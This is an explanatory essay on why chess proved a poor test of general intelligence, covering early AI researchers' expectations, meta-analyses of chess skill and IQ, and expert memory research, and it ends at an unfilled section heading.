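# What the failure of chess to measure general intelligence teaches about AI capability benchmarks

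## Why chess was taken as a test of intelligence

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. People rarely care about the tasks themselves, but a model's score on a few hundred hard exam questions is interesting because it seems to be a sign of something wider, such as an ability to reason. Chess was one of the first tasks used this way. From the late 1940s, when mathematicians first worked out how a computer might play, many researchers and much of the public expected that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the best human players. But Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

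The expectation came from a piece of reasoning that people still apply to AI systems. It goes roughly like this:

1. A system does well at a task.
2. People who do well at that task tend to be able in general.
3. So the system is able in general.

This argument has a logical gap because its second line is about people and its third is about something that may not be a person. Three assumptions would fill the gap. First, success at the task must correlate closely with general ability among people. Second, general ability must cause this correlation, rather than, say, the kind of family that both sends a child to a good school and owns a chess set. Third, the same cause must be at work when the new system does the task.

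When a candidate is human, an employer can often rely on the link alone. If applicants who did well on a puzzle test have usually done well in the job, the next good scorer probably will too, and the employer need not know why. But that pattern was observed in people, so by itself it gives no grounds for expecting anything of a machine. Children who are quick at long division, for example, tend to do well in their other school subjects, but nobody concludes that a pocket calculator would be good at history. Extending the link to a machine requires some further reason, and the obvious one is a shared cause behind both kinds of performance.

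### General ability and how to measure it

"Able in general" has a fairly exact meaning in psychology. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. General intelligence, or *g*, is the single underlying factor that accounts for much of this correlation. Psychologists usually place several broad abilities beneath it, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge (vocabulary, facts and learned procedures), short-term memory (holding information in mind for a few seconds while using it) and processing speed (quickness at simple, repetitive tasks). Chess could plausibly draw on all four, which is part of its appeal as a test, but a link between chess and one of these abilities would be a narrower finding than a link between chess and *g*.

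Psychologists also disagree about what *g* is. Some think it is a real property of brains that makes people better or worse at nearly everything. Others treat it as a summary of test scores, and point out that many separate abilities that help one another develop would produce the same pattern of scores without a single cause. The difference hardly matters for predicting how one person will do, but it matters a good deal for an argument about a machine, because if *g* is only a summary of human test scores, a machine could not have it.

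A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from -1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variance in one quantity that the other explains, which is a quarter at *r* = 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chess skill and *g* correlated at 0.5. The best straight-line estimate of a player's *g* is *r* times their standing in chess, with both measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the average. A player three standard deviations above average at chess would then have an estimated *g* 1.5 above average, or about 122 on an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Individual players would scatter around this estimate with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 - 0.25), or 13 points, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about one such player in six would have an IQ below 110. At *r* = 0.9 the estimate would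 be about 140, and practically none of these players would have an IQ below 110.

General intelligence is a construct, an ability or trait that test makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct. Chess results are excellent evidence about chess ability, but more precise results would not settle whether they are also evidence about reasoning.

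Psychologists use the term near transfer when practice at one task improves performance on similar tasks, as when chess lessons make a pupil better at draughts. They call it far transfer when the improvement extends to loosely related tasks, such as algebra. If chess lessons produced a lot of far transfer, chess skill would correlate with general ability even if general ability didn't help people play chess. The argument about a machine would then depend on whether learning chess also improved the machine's general ability.

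### A common scale for people and machines

Chess had an advantage over most other candidates for a test of intellect, which was an exact and public measure of skill. An Elo rating, which takes its name from its inventor, Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength that chess federations calculate from a player's results against rated opponents. The formula, which appears in FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) (FIDE is the international chess federation), turns the rating gap *D* between two players into an expected score, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half:

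expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(-*D*/400))

For a gap of 200 points, -*D*/400 is -0.5, and 10 to the power -0.5 is about 0.316. The expected score is therefore 1/1.316, or 0.76, so the stronger player should take about 76 points from 100 games. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. Only the gap enters the formula, so a player rated 1200 should do as well against one rated 1000 as one rated 2800 does against one rated 2600.

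Anyone with a list of game results can check the predictions made from chess ratings. Results did not match the probabilities in FIDE's handbook, and after an analysis in 2023, FIDE compressed the entire rating system on 1 March 2024 to bring the two back into line. No comparable check exists for general intelligence, because nobody can test it against a known quantity and score the result.

A chess program that enters tournaments gets an Elo rating on the same scale as the people it plays. This made it tempting to assume that a program with a grandmaster's rating also had a grandmaster's other mental abilities.

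### What the founders of AI expected

The idea that a chess machine would tell us something about the nature of the mind is much older than the computer. In 1770 the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a robed figure that played strong chess before audiences for 84 years, with a human player hidden inside. Charles Babbage, who later designed the never-built Analytical Engine, played the Turk twice and then sketched his own chess machine. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of computer chess, Nathan Ensmenger (2011) attributes the fascination with such machines to the game's reputation. Chess had long been regarded as the highest form of human intellect, and many people took skill at it as a strong sign of general intelligence.

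Spectators were already trying to infer how the Turk worked from its results, and they did not always reason well. Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Turk must contain a person because it sometimes lost, whereas a true machine would win every game. He was right that it contained a person, but he had assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that wins occasionally. The mathematician Claude Shannon later called the argument a plain non sequitur.

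The psychologist Alfred Binet, who later devised the first practical intelligence test, studied human chess players in the 1890s, and Kasparov credits him with first using chess as a model for research on reasoning. Gobet and Campitelli's *Intelligence and chess* describes Binet's work as an early example of research into the inborn characteristics that high ability might require. Another line of research, which began with the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in 1946, examines how experts think and how novices become experts. The two have developed almost independently, so much of the best-known research on chess players has little to do with whether they are unusually intelligent.

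Shannon, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives four reasons for starting with chess. The moves and the goal are sharply defined, the problem is neither trivial nor too hard to solve, and the discrete positions suit a digital computer. The fourth reason is that people generally believe skilful play requires "thinking", so a solution would force them either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or to restrict their concept of thinking further.

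Shannon did not say which of the two it would be. Ensmenger counts him among those who saw chess mastery as an indicator of general intelligence, but in the 1950 paper Shannon only reports what people generally think. He hoped, more practically, that chess would act as a "wedge" for similar problems of greater significance, and he listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including ones that would design electrical filters, translate between languages or orchestrate a melody. His popular article *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950) describes the chess problem as "of no importance in itself". He hoped engineers would learn methods from chess and use them elsewhere, which does not require the chess program itself to be good at translation.

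Shannon's arithmetic was one good reason to believe that chess requires thought. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about a thousand possibilities for one move by each side and about 10^120 for a game of 40 moves. A machine that examined one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Since a program could not examine every variation, it would have to rely on general principles and what Shannon called "something of the nature of judgement".

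Shannon's 1950 paper expressed the judgement of a chess position as a sum. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with a small deduction for badly placed pawns and a small bonus for having more legal moves. In his simplest design, the program follows every line of play to a fixed depth, applies the sum to the positions it reaches, and picks the move that comes out best against the opponent's best replies. Shannon thought this design had basic weaknesses and also proposed a more selective one. Still, the same paper that raised the question of mechanized thinking gave a method for playing chess that required no general ability, though nobody could know in 1950 how well it would play.

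Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, went further in a 1958 paper on chess programs and complexity. They called chess the intellectual game par excellence, and wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger attributes these words to a 1973 paper by Simon and the psychologist William Chase, but they appear in the 1958 one.) As a claim about all machines, this assumes without argument that a machine must be good at chess for the same reasons a person is. It is more reasonable as a claim about the kind of machine they had in mind. Newell and Simon used programs as theories of human problem solving, and tried to reproduce the steps a player goes through. A program of that kind that played as well as a master would have shared some of the master's method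 as well as the results.

### The fruit fly

By the 1970s researchers liked to call chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly on which geneticists had worked out much of their science. The phrase goes back to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, whose Moscow institute owned one of the few computers able to play real chess. Ensmenger dates the remark to 1965 and says Kronrod was justifying the use of expensive computer time on a game. John McCarthy (1989), who gave AI its name, recalled in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* that Kronrod was probably replying to physicists who wanted the machine for themselves. McCarthy dated the remark to 1966, during a telegraph match between Moscow and McCarthy's university, Stanford, but later settled on 1965 as well.

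The comparison with fruit flies defends chess as a convenient subject for experiments. McCarthy imagined someone telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 that elephants are far more useful than fruit flies, and Morgan answering that flies breed in two weeks, cost little to feed and live by the thousand in a bottle. Chess was convenient too. Ensmenger lists its large technical literature, international competitions and standard way of recording games among its attractions for AI researchers. These conveniences don't make chess a measure of intelligence, and a program's improvement at chess does not by itself show that machines have improved at anything else. In *AI as Sport* (1997), McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had devoted themselves to racing fruit flies.

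Researchers did not keep the two uses of chess separate, and McCarthy's 1989 lecture includes both. He told philosophers who thought machine intelligence impossible in principle to consider how steadily chess programs were improving, which treats chess strength as evidence of intelligence. In the same lecture he described a small experiment that is evidence against that view. In 1974 the computer scientist Hans Berliner had used an endgame position to show that programs needed an overall strategy. A human player can see, without working through Black's individual moves, that White's king can walk around a chain of pawns and capture one of them. Black's king cannot interfere because it must stay near a white pawn that threatens to become a queen. On the morning of the lecture, McCarthy had asked some of the competitors at the world computer chess championship to try the position on their programs.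 All the programs solved it in three to twenty seconds without such a plan, by searching through the moves with the help of a table of positions they had already examined.

His other example came from medicine. MYCIN, a program of hand-written rules, was good at diagnosing bacterial infections but had no notion of what a bacterium, a doctor or a hospital was. In a person, diagnostic skill would have been very good evidence of such knowledge, because people acquire the skill through years of study and practice among doctors and patients, whereas MYCIN got its rules from its programmers.

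### Hofstadter's prediction

Douglas Hofstadter turned the general expectation into a forecast in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. He predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs that could might come, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

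Hofstadter's claim that unbeatable chess requires general intelligence is stronger than Shannon's, which left people free to narrow their idea of thinking whenever a machine succeeded. If Hofstadter was right, the correlation among human players hardly matters, because any system that plays well enough must have the general ability, whatever it is made of. Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Gödel, Escher, Bach* that the forecast seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he allows that hindsight may be deceiving him. The forecast was at least easy to test, since a single program that beat everyone at chess and could do nothing else would refute it.

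## How closely chess skill follows cognitive ability in people

The inference from chess to general intelligence starts with the claim that people who play chess well tend to have high general ability. Psychologists have been testing this claim for about a century, and their results conflict. In 1927 Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik reported that eight grandmasters did no better on tests of general intelligence and visual memory than people who didn't play chess. *The general intelligence and spatial abilities of gifted young Belgian chess players* (Frydman and Lynn, 1992) reports an average IQ of 121 among 33 tournament players aged 8 to 13. Samples this small can easily mislead, and talented children differ from grandmasters in many ways besides playing strength.

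Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, did a meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of results from separate samples. They went through 2,287 articles and found 19 studies, with 1,779 participants, that measured both chess skill and some cognitive ability. Some studies measured chess skill by rating, and others by a test of finding the best move in a position. The average correlation was 0.24, so cognitive ability accounted for about 6% of the variance in chess skill.

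The table gives the correlations for different abilities and groups of players. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true values compatible with the data.

| Ability and group | Correlation with chess skill | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid reasoning, all players | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Acquired knowledge, all players | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Short-term memory, all players | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.37 |
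| Processing speed, all players | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.39 |
| Full-scale IQ, all players | 0.10 | -0.19 to 0.38 |
| Numerical ability, all players | 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Verbal ability, all players | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Visuospatial ability, all players | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| Fluid reasoning, under 18 on average | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.38 |
| Fluid reasoning, adults | 0.11 | -0.01 to 0.22 |
| Fluid reasoning, unranked players | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.38 |
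| Fluid reasoning, ranked players | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.25 |

The average correlation of 0.10 for full-scale IQ looks oddly low, since an IQ score sums up the separate abilities and ought to correlate with chess about as well as they do. But the average comes from only six correlations, and one of them, from 23 strong young players in England, was -0.51. Without that group, the average rises to 0.24. The result was not an outlier under the rule Burgoyne and colleagues used, so there is no good statistical reason to drop it. Still, an average that depends this much on 23 children is weak evidence, and the results for the four separate abilities are better evidence.

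In a correction with the same title, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) fixed a mistake in how they had weighted studies that gave several tests to the same people. The overall average correlation fell slightly, to 0.22. The correlations with fluid reasoning and short-term memory remained statistically significant, but those with acquired knowledge and processing speed did not, so chance could plausibly explain them. In both versions, they looked for signs that studies with unwelcome results had gone unpublished and found no consistent pattern. The table and calculations below use the original figures.

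### What a correlation of 0.24 permits

Burgoyne and colleagues suggest treating the average correlation across the four abilities, 0.24, as an approximation of the correlation between chess skill and *g*. On that reading, a player one standard deviation above average at chess has an expected IQ 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above the players' mean. The standard deviation around this estimate is 15 × √(1 - 0.24²), or about 14.6 points, which is less than half a point below the 15 points it would be without knowing how well the person plays.

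A player three standard deviations above average in chess skill, who would stand out at most clubs, has an expected IQ about 11 points above the players' mean. Nearly one in four such players would still be below that mean. If chess skill and IQ both follow bell curves, guessing that the better of two randomly chosen players has the higher IQ will be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

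The players' mean was 120.5 in the five studies that reported full-scale IQ. Some of the excess over 100 probably comes from out-of-date scoring, because each generation tends to do better than the last on the same test and publishers only occasionally reset the average to 100.

### Children, adults and types of test

The correlations for young and adult players (0.32 and 0.11) are almost the same as those for unranked and ranked players (0.32 and 0.14) because the groups overlap heavily. All the adult samples consisted of ranked players, and most of the young players were unranked. The researchers also used ratings to measure the skill of ranked players, but a chess test for nearly all the unranked ones. Age, experience of competitive chess and type of measurement therefore changed together, and nobody can tell from these studies which of them weakened the correlation. When Burgoyne and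 colleagues compared ranked young players (0.27) with ranked adults (0.11), the difference was not statistically significant.

Some of the higher correlation among beginners could come from the similar format of chess tests and intelligence tests. In a chess test, as in many intelligence tests, a person solves a series of puzzles alone, often against the clock, whereas a tournament game lasts for hours and is played against an opponent.

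Visuospatial ability correlated less with chess skill than numerical or verbal ability did, which is surprising because players have to imagine positions that are not yet on the board. In adult samples the correlation was 0.03. Frydman and Lynn had concluded that strong play requires high spatial ability, because the young Belgian players they tested averaged 129 on the "performance" half of the IQ test and 109 on the verbal half. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2007), in *Does Chess Need Intelligence?*, object that several of the performance subtests don't measure spatial ability, and that most of them depend heavily on speed.

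### Whether the correlation is really weak

A correlation depends on who is in the sample as well as on how the two quantities are related. In Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016), Burgoyne compares expert chess with top-level basketball, where height has essentially no correlation with points scored. Height helps people play basketball, but nearly everyone at that level is already tall. Statisticians call this range restriction.

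Among the ranked players in the meta-analysis, the average standard deviation of ratings within a sample was 148 Elo points. The usual figure for rated players is 200. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would have been in a group with the full spread. If *r* is the correlation in the sample, and *k* is the full spread divided by the sample's spread, then

corrected *r* = *rk* / √(1 - *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

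For ranked players, *r* is 0.14 and *k* is 200/148, or 1.35, so the corrected correlation is 0.189/1.008, or about 0.19. Rated players are a select group too, because most people who know the rules never enter a tournament. Nobody knows the spread among everyone who plays, but if it were 400 points, *k* would be 2.70 and the corrected correlation would be about 0.36. A correlation of 0.36 would explain 13% of the variance, compared with 2% for the uncorrected 0.14.

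The correction raises the correlation but leaves the expected IQ difference per rating point unchanged. In all three cases, 100 extra Elo points go with about 1.4 extra points on an IQ-type scale. A player with a 400-point advantage, who should score 91 points in 100 games, would have an expected lead of only about 6 IQ points. The correlation rises because the wider group varies more in chess strength, while the scatter in IQ among players of the same rating stays the same.

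The formula also assumes that the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout. If ability matters more to beginners than to experts, 0.36 is too low for players as a whole and too high for experts. Another reason for caution is that Burgoyne's basketball comparison concerns a narrow spread of ability, which the players in these studies did not have. In the studies that reported full-scale IQ, its standard deviation averaged 14.8, almost the same as in the general population, which suggests that the narrowing was mainly in the players' ratings.

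Chess ratings and IQ scores would both come out slightly differently on another occasion, and this random error also lowers the measured correlation between them. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If both reliabilities are 0.9, a correlation of 0.24 becomes 0.27, and if both are 0.8, it becomes 0.30. Burgoyne and colleagues did not make this correction because few of the studies reported reliabilities.

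For ranked players, the wide 400-point spread and reliabilities of 0.9 give a correlation of about 0.4. This is respectable by the standards of psychology, but it depends on a guess about the spread. Even at 0.4, cognitive ability leaves 84% of the variance in chess skill unexplained.

### Players and non-players

Correlations among players leave out everyone who never took up the game, so *Checking the “Academic Selection” argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) combined seven studies comparing players with non-players, with 485 participants in total. The players scored 0.49 standard deviations higher in cognitive ability on average, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.72. That gap is about 7 points on an IQ scale and puts the average player ahead of roughly 69% of non-players. In the six studies that matched the two groups for education as well as age, the gap was 0.38 standard deviations.

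If these figures are right, learning that someone plays chess raises the best estimate of their cognitive ability about twice as much as learning that a player is one standard deviation better at chess than the average player. The evidence is thin, though, because the seven studies used different tests, some of which measure quite narrow skills such as planning or attention. Sala and colleagues also had too few results to say whether the gap between players and non-players is larger for experts than for casual players.

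*Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* raises the possibility that some of the gap also comes from far transfer, meaning that playing chess improves other cognitive abilities. Only experiments with chess lessons can test this.

Sala and colleagues compared chess players with non-players to address a broader dispute about expertise. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson had argued that scientists and other professionals score well on intelligence tests because universities use similar tests to decide whom to train. In his view, high scores get people into the training, which then makes them experts. But chess clubs admit anyone, and chess players still score higher than non-players, so admission tests cannot be the whole explanation. Selection could still happen without a test. Children who lose every game may give up chess, and if less able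 children lose more often at first, those who remain will be more able than average.

### Practice and ability among experts

Ericsson argued mainly that general ability helps beginners, but that over years of training experts acquire specialised skills that gradually make it unnecessary. He thought expertise depended on deliberate practice, which is training aimed at particular weaknesses. In 2007 he and two co-authors wrote that IQ does not correlate with expert performance in fields such as chess and medicine. Zach Hambrick, who co-wrote the 2016 meta-analysis, is among Ericsson's best-known critics. Hambrick and colleagues accept that practice is important, but they found that it leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained, and they think ability accounts for part of the rest.

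The two sides disagree less about chess than their heated argument suggests. Hambrick told Michigan State University that people may be able to get around limits in their ability as they learn more about the game, but he doubts that this works in every field. In an earlier study, he and a colleague found that working memory predicted how well pianists could sight-read unfamiliar music, even among pianists with a lot of practice.

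The meta-analysis leaves open whether fluid reasoning is related to chess skill among experts. In samples with an average rating of 2000 or more, the correlation was -0.10, with an interval from -0.34 to 0.14. These results are compatible with either the zero correlation Ericsson claimed or a small positive one, which range restriction would make harder to detect.

Bilalić and colleagues measured both cognitive ability and practice in 57 children from chess clubs at four schools in Oxfordshire. The children took four parts of a standard intelligence test and a 55-item chess test. They and their parents estimated how many hours each child had spent on chess, and the children also kept diaries for about half a year. Chess scores correlated at 0.55 with IQ and at 0.90 with practice (on a logarithmic scale). Age and gender accounted for 43% of the variance in chess scores. Adding IQ brought this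 to 57%, and adding practice brought it to 86%. IQ was still a significant predictor after the researchers allowed for practice, but a much weaker one.

The 23 strongest children, all boys, played in local, national or international competitions. Their average IQ was 133, against 114 for the other children. Within this elite group, however, boys with higher IQs tended to have lower ratings. This is the correlation of -0.51 that lowered the meta-analysis's overall estimate.

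Bilalić and colleagues attribute the reversal to practice. Among the elite boys, those with higher IQs had practised less (*r* = -0.44), and practice correlated with rating (*r* = 0.69). One might expect this in a group selected for skill, because a child can become a strong player by learning quickly or by practising a lot. Among strong players, the quick learners will therefore often have practised less, even though IQ and practice rose together in the full sample.

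Practice does not explain the whole reversal. With these three correlations, the standard adjustment for practice weakens the correlation between IQ and rating from -0.51 to about -0.32, which could easily be chance in a group of 23. The ratings also covered a narrow range, with a standard deviation of 109. When the researchers used the chess test instead of ratings for the same boys, the correlation with IQ was only -0.21. This group is therefore weak evidence that intelligence makes strong young players worse.

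The best evidence on the other side comes from Austria, where Roland Grabner, Elsbeth Stern and Aljoscha Neubauer (2007) tested 90 tournament players of widely varying strength and found a correlation of 0.35 between full-scale IQ and rating. Numerical ability was most closely linked to playing strength. The IQ correlation is close to the 0.36 obtained by correcting the meta-analysis for a 400-point spread, but the agreement may be partly luck because the 400 is a guess.

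Ericsson replied that the players had volunteered after announcements at clubs and tournaments promised them information about their intelligence and personality. Strong players with high IQs might have been especially keen to volunteer. In *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (2022), the statistician Bruno Wiesend recovered the data from a published graph and found two clusters of numerical IQ, around 98 and 126, which he takes as proof that Ericsson was right. The clusters do suggest an unusual sample, but they don't show that the correlation is an artefact. It would be one only if the decision to volunteer depended on IQ and playing strength in combination, and nobody has data on the players who stayed away.

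Vaci, Edelsbrunner, Stern and colleagues (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, then followed the ratings of the same Austrian players over 22 years. They reported that the more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice, improving faster, reaching a higher peak and holding off decline better in old age. If this is correct, Ericsson was wrong to think that practice replaces ability, because ability makes each hour of practice more productive. Grabner, a co-author, added in a University of Graz article that numerical intelligence was still no substitute for practice.

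Wiesend's main objections to this study are that the players took the intelligence tests only once, in 2003 or 2004, and that the analysis treats their scores as fixed for the whole period, although fluid reasoning declines from early adulthood. This may not matter much if the players' scores stayed in roughly the same order as they aged.

Wiesend's other objection is more serious. Each player contributed about 20 observations, and he says the analysis treats them as if they came from different people. Strong players tend to enter more tournaments, so such an analysis can make it look as if playing more games made them strong. Wiesend ran the same model on 90 randomly chosen German players, and those who played more games a year had clearly higher ratings. When he allowed each player a separate skill level, the effect of playing more games disappeared in adults.

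The German data contained no IQ scores, so Wiesend could not test the claim about intelligence directly. The journal rejected his critique. He also complained that Hambrick, a party to the dispute, had edited the original paper for the journal. The journal looked into the complaint and left the paper unchanged. Tournament games are a rough measure of practice because they leave out the hours a player spends studying at home. It seems likely that more able people learn chess faster, but the Austrian study is not strong evidence that the advantage grows with practice.

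A later online study by Grabner, Bilalić and colleagues at the University of Graz and elsewhere measures ability, motivation, personality and practice together. It again relies on volunteers and offers them feedback on their abilities, so Ericsson's objection would also apply to it.

### Chess compared with the tasks in intelligence tests

Psychologists also estimate general ability from performance on particular tasks, which can be compared with chess as measures of that ability. Sala and colleagues list approximate correlations between several of these tasks and full-scale IQ. The highest is for Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of an abstract pattern. The table shows what each correlation implies about a person who scores one standard deviation above average on the task.

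| Task | Correlation with IQ | Expected IQ above the group's mean | Remaining spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raven's Progressive Matrices | 0.80 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 0.46 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| Mental rotation of shapes | 0.41 | 6.2 | 13.7 |
| Block-tapping (short-term memory) | 0.38 | 5.7 | 13.9 |
| Chess, ranked players, corrected for a 400-point spread | 0.36 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
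| Chess, average of the meta-analysis | 0.24 | 3.6 | 14.6 |

At the highest estimate, chess skill correlates with general ability about as closely as memory for the order in which someone taps a row of blocks, and no psychologist would measure intelligence by block-tapping alone. Scores on Raven's matrices correlate with general ability far more closely than either. The test also takes less than an hour, whereas a stable chess rating requires many tournament games.

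Among the Oxfordshire children, though, the chess test correlated with the four IQ subtests about as strongly as the subtests correlated with one another. Its correlations with them were 0.26, 0.28, 0.50 and 0.58, while those among the subtests were between 0.32 and 0.51. These children had been playing for about four years on average, and the abler ones had generally practised more, so ability and practice both tended to raise the abler children's scores.

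Tests of fluid reasoning use unfamiliar problems partly so that people start from a similar position. Adult chess players cannot be assumed to do so. One club player may have reached a rating with little effort and another may have reached the same rating after thousands of hours of study, and the rating alone does not distinguish them.

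## What chess players learn, and whether it helps with anything else

Strong players have usually studied chess for thousands of hours. If studying chess strengthens general abilities such as concentration and reasoning, chess lessons should help children with mathematics, and chess may explain some of the difference in ability between players and non-players. If players mainly learn facts about chess, neither follows. Psychologists have investigated the question by examining what masters remember and by teaching chess to schoolchildren.

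### Remembering a position after five seconds

De Groot looked for differences in how masters and weaker players choose a move, and found surprisingly few. Masters considered about as many moves and looked about as far ahead, but they spent their time on better moves. A memory test separated the players much more clearly. De Groot briefly showed them an unfamiliar position from a master game, took it away and asked them to set it up on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that a grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after two to five seconds, while the weakest player in the study, still a good club player, placed barely half.

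Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, made this test famous by comparing real positions with random ones. Their only three subjects, a master, a good club player and a beginner, each saw a position for five seconds and then reconstructed it. The master was evidently the computer scientist Hans Berliner, since the paper thanks him for a "masterful performance as a subject". On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, Berliner placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, Berliner's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

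An excellent general memory would have helped with both kinds of board, so Berliner's advantage must have come from something in the real positions. He remembered 16 of 25 pieces, well short of the grandmaster's 93%, but he complained that some positions looked unreasonable or came from the middle of an exchange. On nine calmer positions, the scores rose to 81% for Berliner, 49% for the club player and 33% for the beginner. Berliner recognised four of the nine games, but this made almost no difference to how many pieces he remembered.

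### Chunks and templates

Chase and Simon proposed that strong players see familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but one item can stand for a whole group they already know. Most readers could remember the word "elephant" after a glance but would struggle with eight random letters.

To find the chunks, Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the gaps between pieces. They counted pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other as one chunk, and took a longer pause to mark the start of another. Pieces in the same chunk usually defended each other, stood side by side or had the same colour. Pieces separated by a long pause shared these relationships little more often than chance would produce. Berliner's first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average in the middle-game positions, and the beginner's contained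 2.4. More than three quarters of Berliner's chunks belonged to three very common types: chains of pawns, a castled king with its defenders, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

Berliner recalled nearly eight chunks per position, while the other two recalled between five and six. This result did not fit the idea that everyone has about the same number of places in short-term memory, which implies that everyone should recall about the same number of chunks.

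Simon and his colleagues later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, and most writers quote 50,000. An educated adult knows roughly that many words, and learning that many chunks would take at least ten years. Chunks are supposed to help with playing as well as remembering, because a familiar pattern brings a plausible move to mind. This would explain how de Groot's masters found better moves without searching through more of them.

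The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 50,000 patterns was far too many, since players might store a general version of each pattern and apply it to either colour, anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this idea with mirror images. Flipping a position from left to right leaves every attack and defence intact, and unless a player can still castle, it does not change who is winning. Someone who remembered only the relationships between pieces should recall the flipped position just as well. Masters recalled 77% of the pieces when left and right were as usual, and 63% when they were swapped. Weaker players also lost about a fifth of their recall. Flipping the board from top to bottom, so that each side took over the other's formation, made no reliable difference.

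Gobet and Simon also ran a computer simulation that stored only patterns on particular squares. It lost 11.4 percentage points when they flipped the boards from left to right, close to the 10.3 that the human players lost. Much of what players know about chess therefore seems to be tied to exact squares, and some of it doesn't help when a position is mirrored.

The original theory could not easily explain two other findings. Masters can still remember a position after doing a different task, which ought to have cleared their short-term memory. They can also take in more pieces in a few seconds than a handful of small chunks would allow. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that players turn some chunks into templates. A template describes a familiar type of position, usually one that arises from a common opening. It has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, plus slots that the player quickly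 fills with the details of the position at hand. Learning one may take hours, and Gobet and Simon expect masters to have several thousand. Templates would explain why masters sometimes put down more than ten pieces without a pause.

Chess masters recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks often say that their advantage disappears entirely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group had beaten the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had three players. The advantage is roughly one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five extra pieces on real positions. Gobet and Simon think it arises because random boards contain a few familiar patterns by chance and masters know more patterns.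 *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016), a meta-analysis covering games and other fields such as music and programming, found a correlation of 0.41 between expertise and recall of scrambled material. The correlation fell to 0.29 after allowing for studies that had probably gone unpublished.

A better general memory could also help masters on random boards. Gobet and Simon rejected this explanation because earlier studies had found masters no better than other people at remembering material unrelated to chess. But Burgoyne and colleagues have since found a weak correlation between chess skill and short-term memory, so general memory may contribute a little. It can't explain most of masters' advantage on real positions, since it would help nearly as much on random ones.

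### Why this knowledge should be of little use elsewhere

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task improves another only to the extent that the two share elements. In one of their experiments, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the right answer after each guess. They became more accurate with practice, but most improved less on figures of similar size but different shape. The exception was a person who had noticed that they tended to guess too low and could correct for it. That correction works for any shape, so it was an element the two tasks shared.

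If Thorndike and Woodworth were right, most chess knowledge should be useless outside chess. Knowing where the pawns usually stand in front of a castled king doesn't help anyone with fractions or reading. Chess does overlap somewhat with school mathematics, because players add up the values of pieces and find squares by their coordinates, so one might expect small improvements in those topics. Players' knowledge also becomes more specialised as they improve. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) cites research showing that skill carries over only partly between chess openings, just as medical skill does between cardiology and neurology.

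Supporters of chess in schools usually argue that chess demands concentration, working memory and fluid reasoning, so playing should strengthen these abilities, and children could then use them in any subject. The recall experiments do not refute this, because a master could have gained both a large store of patterns and better concentration. To test the claim, researchers have to teach chess to some children and not to others.

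### The missing control group

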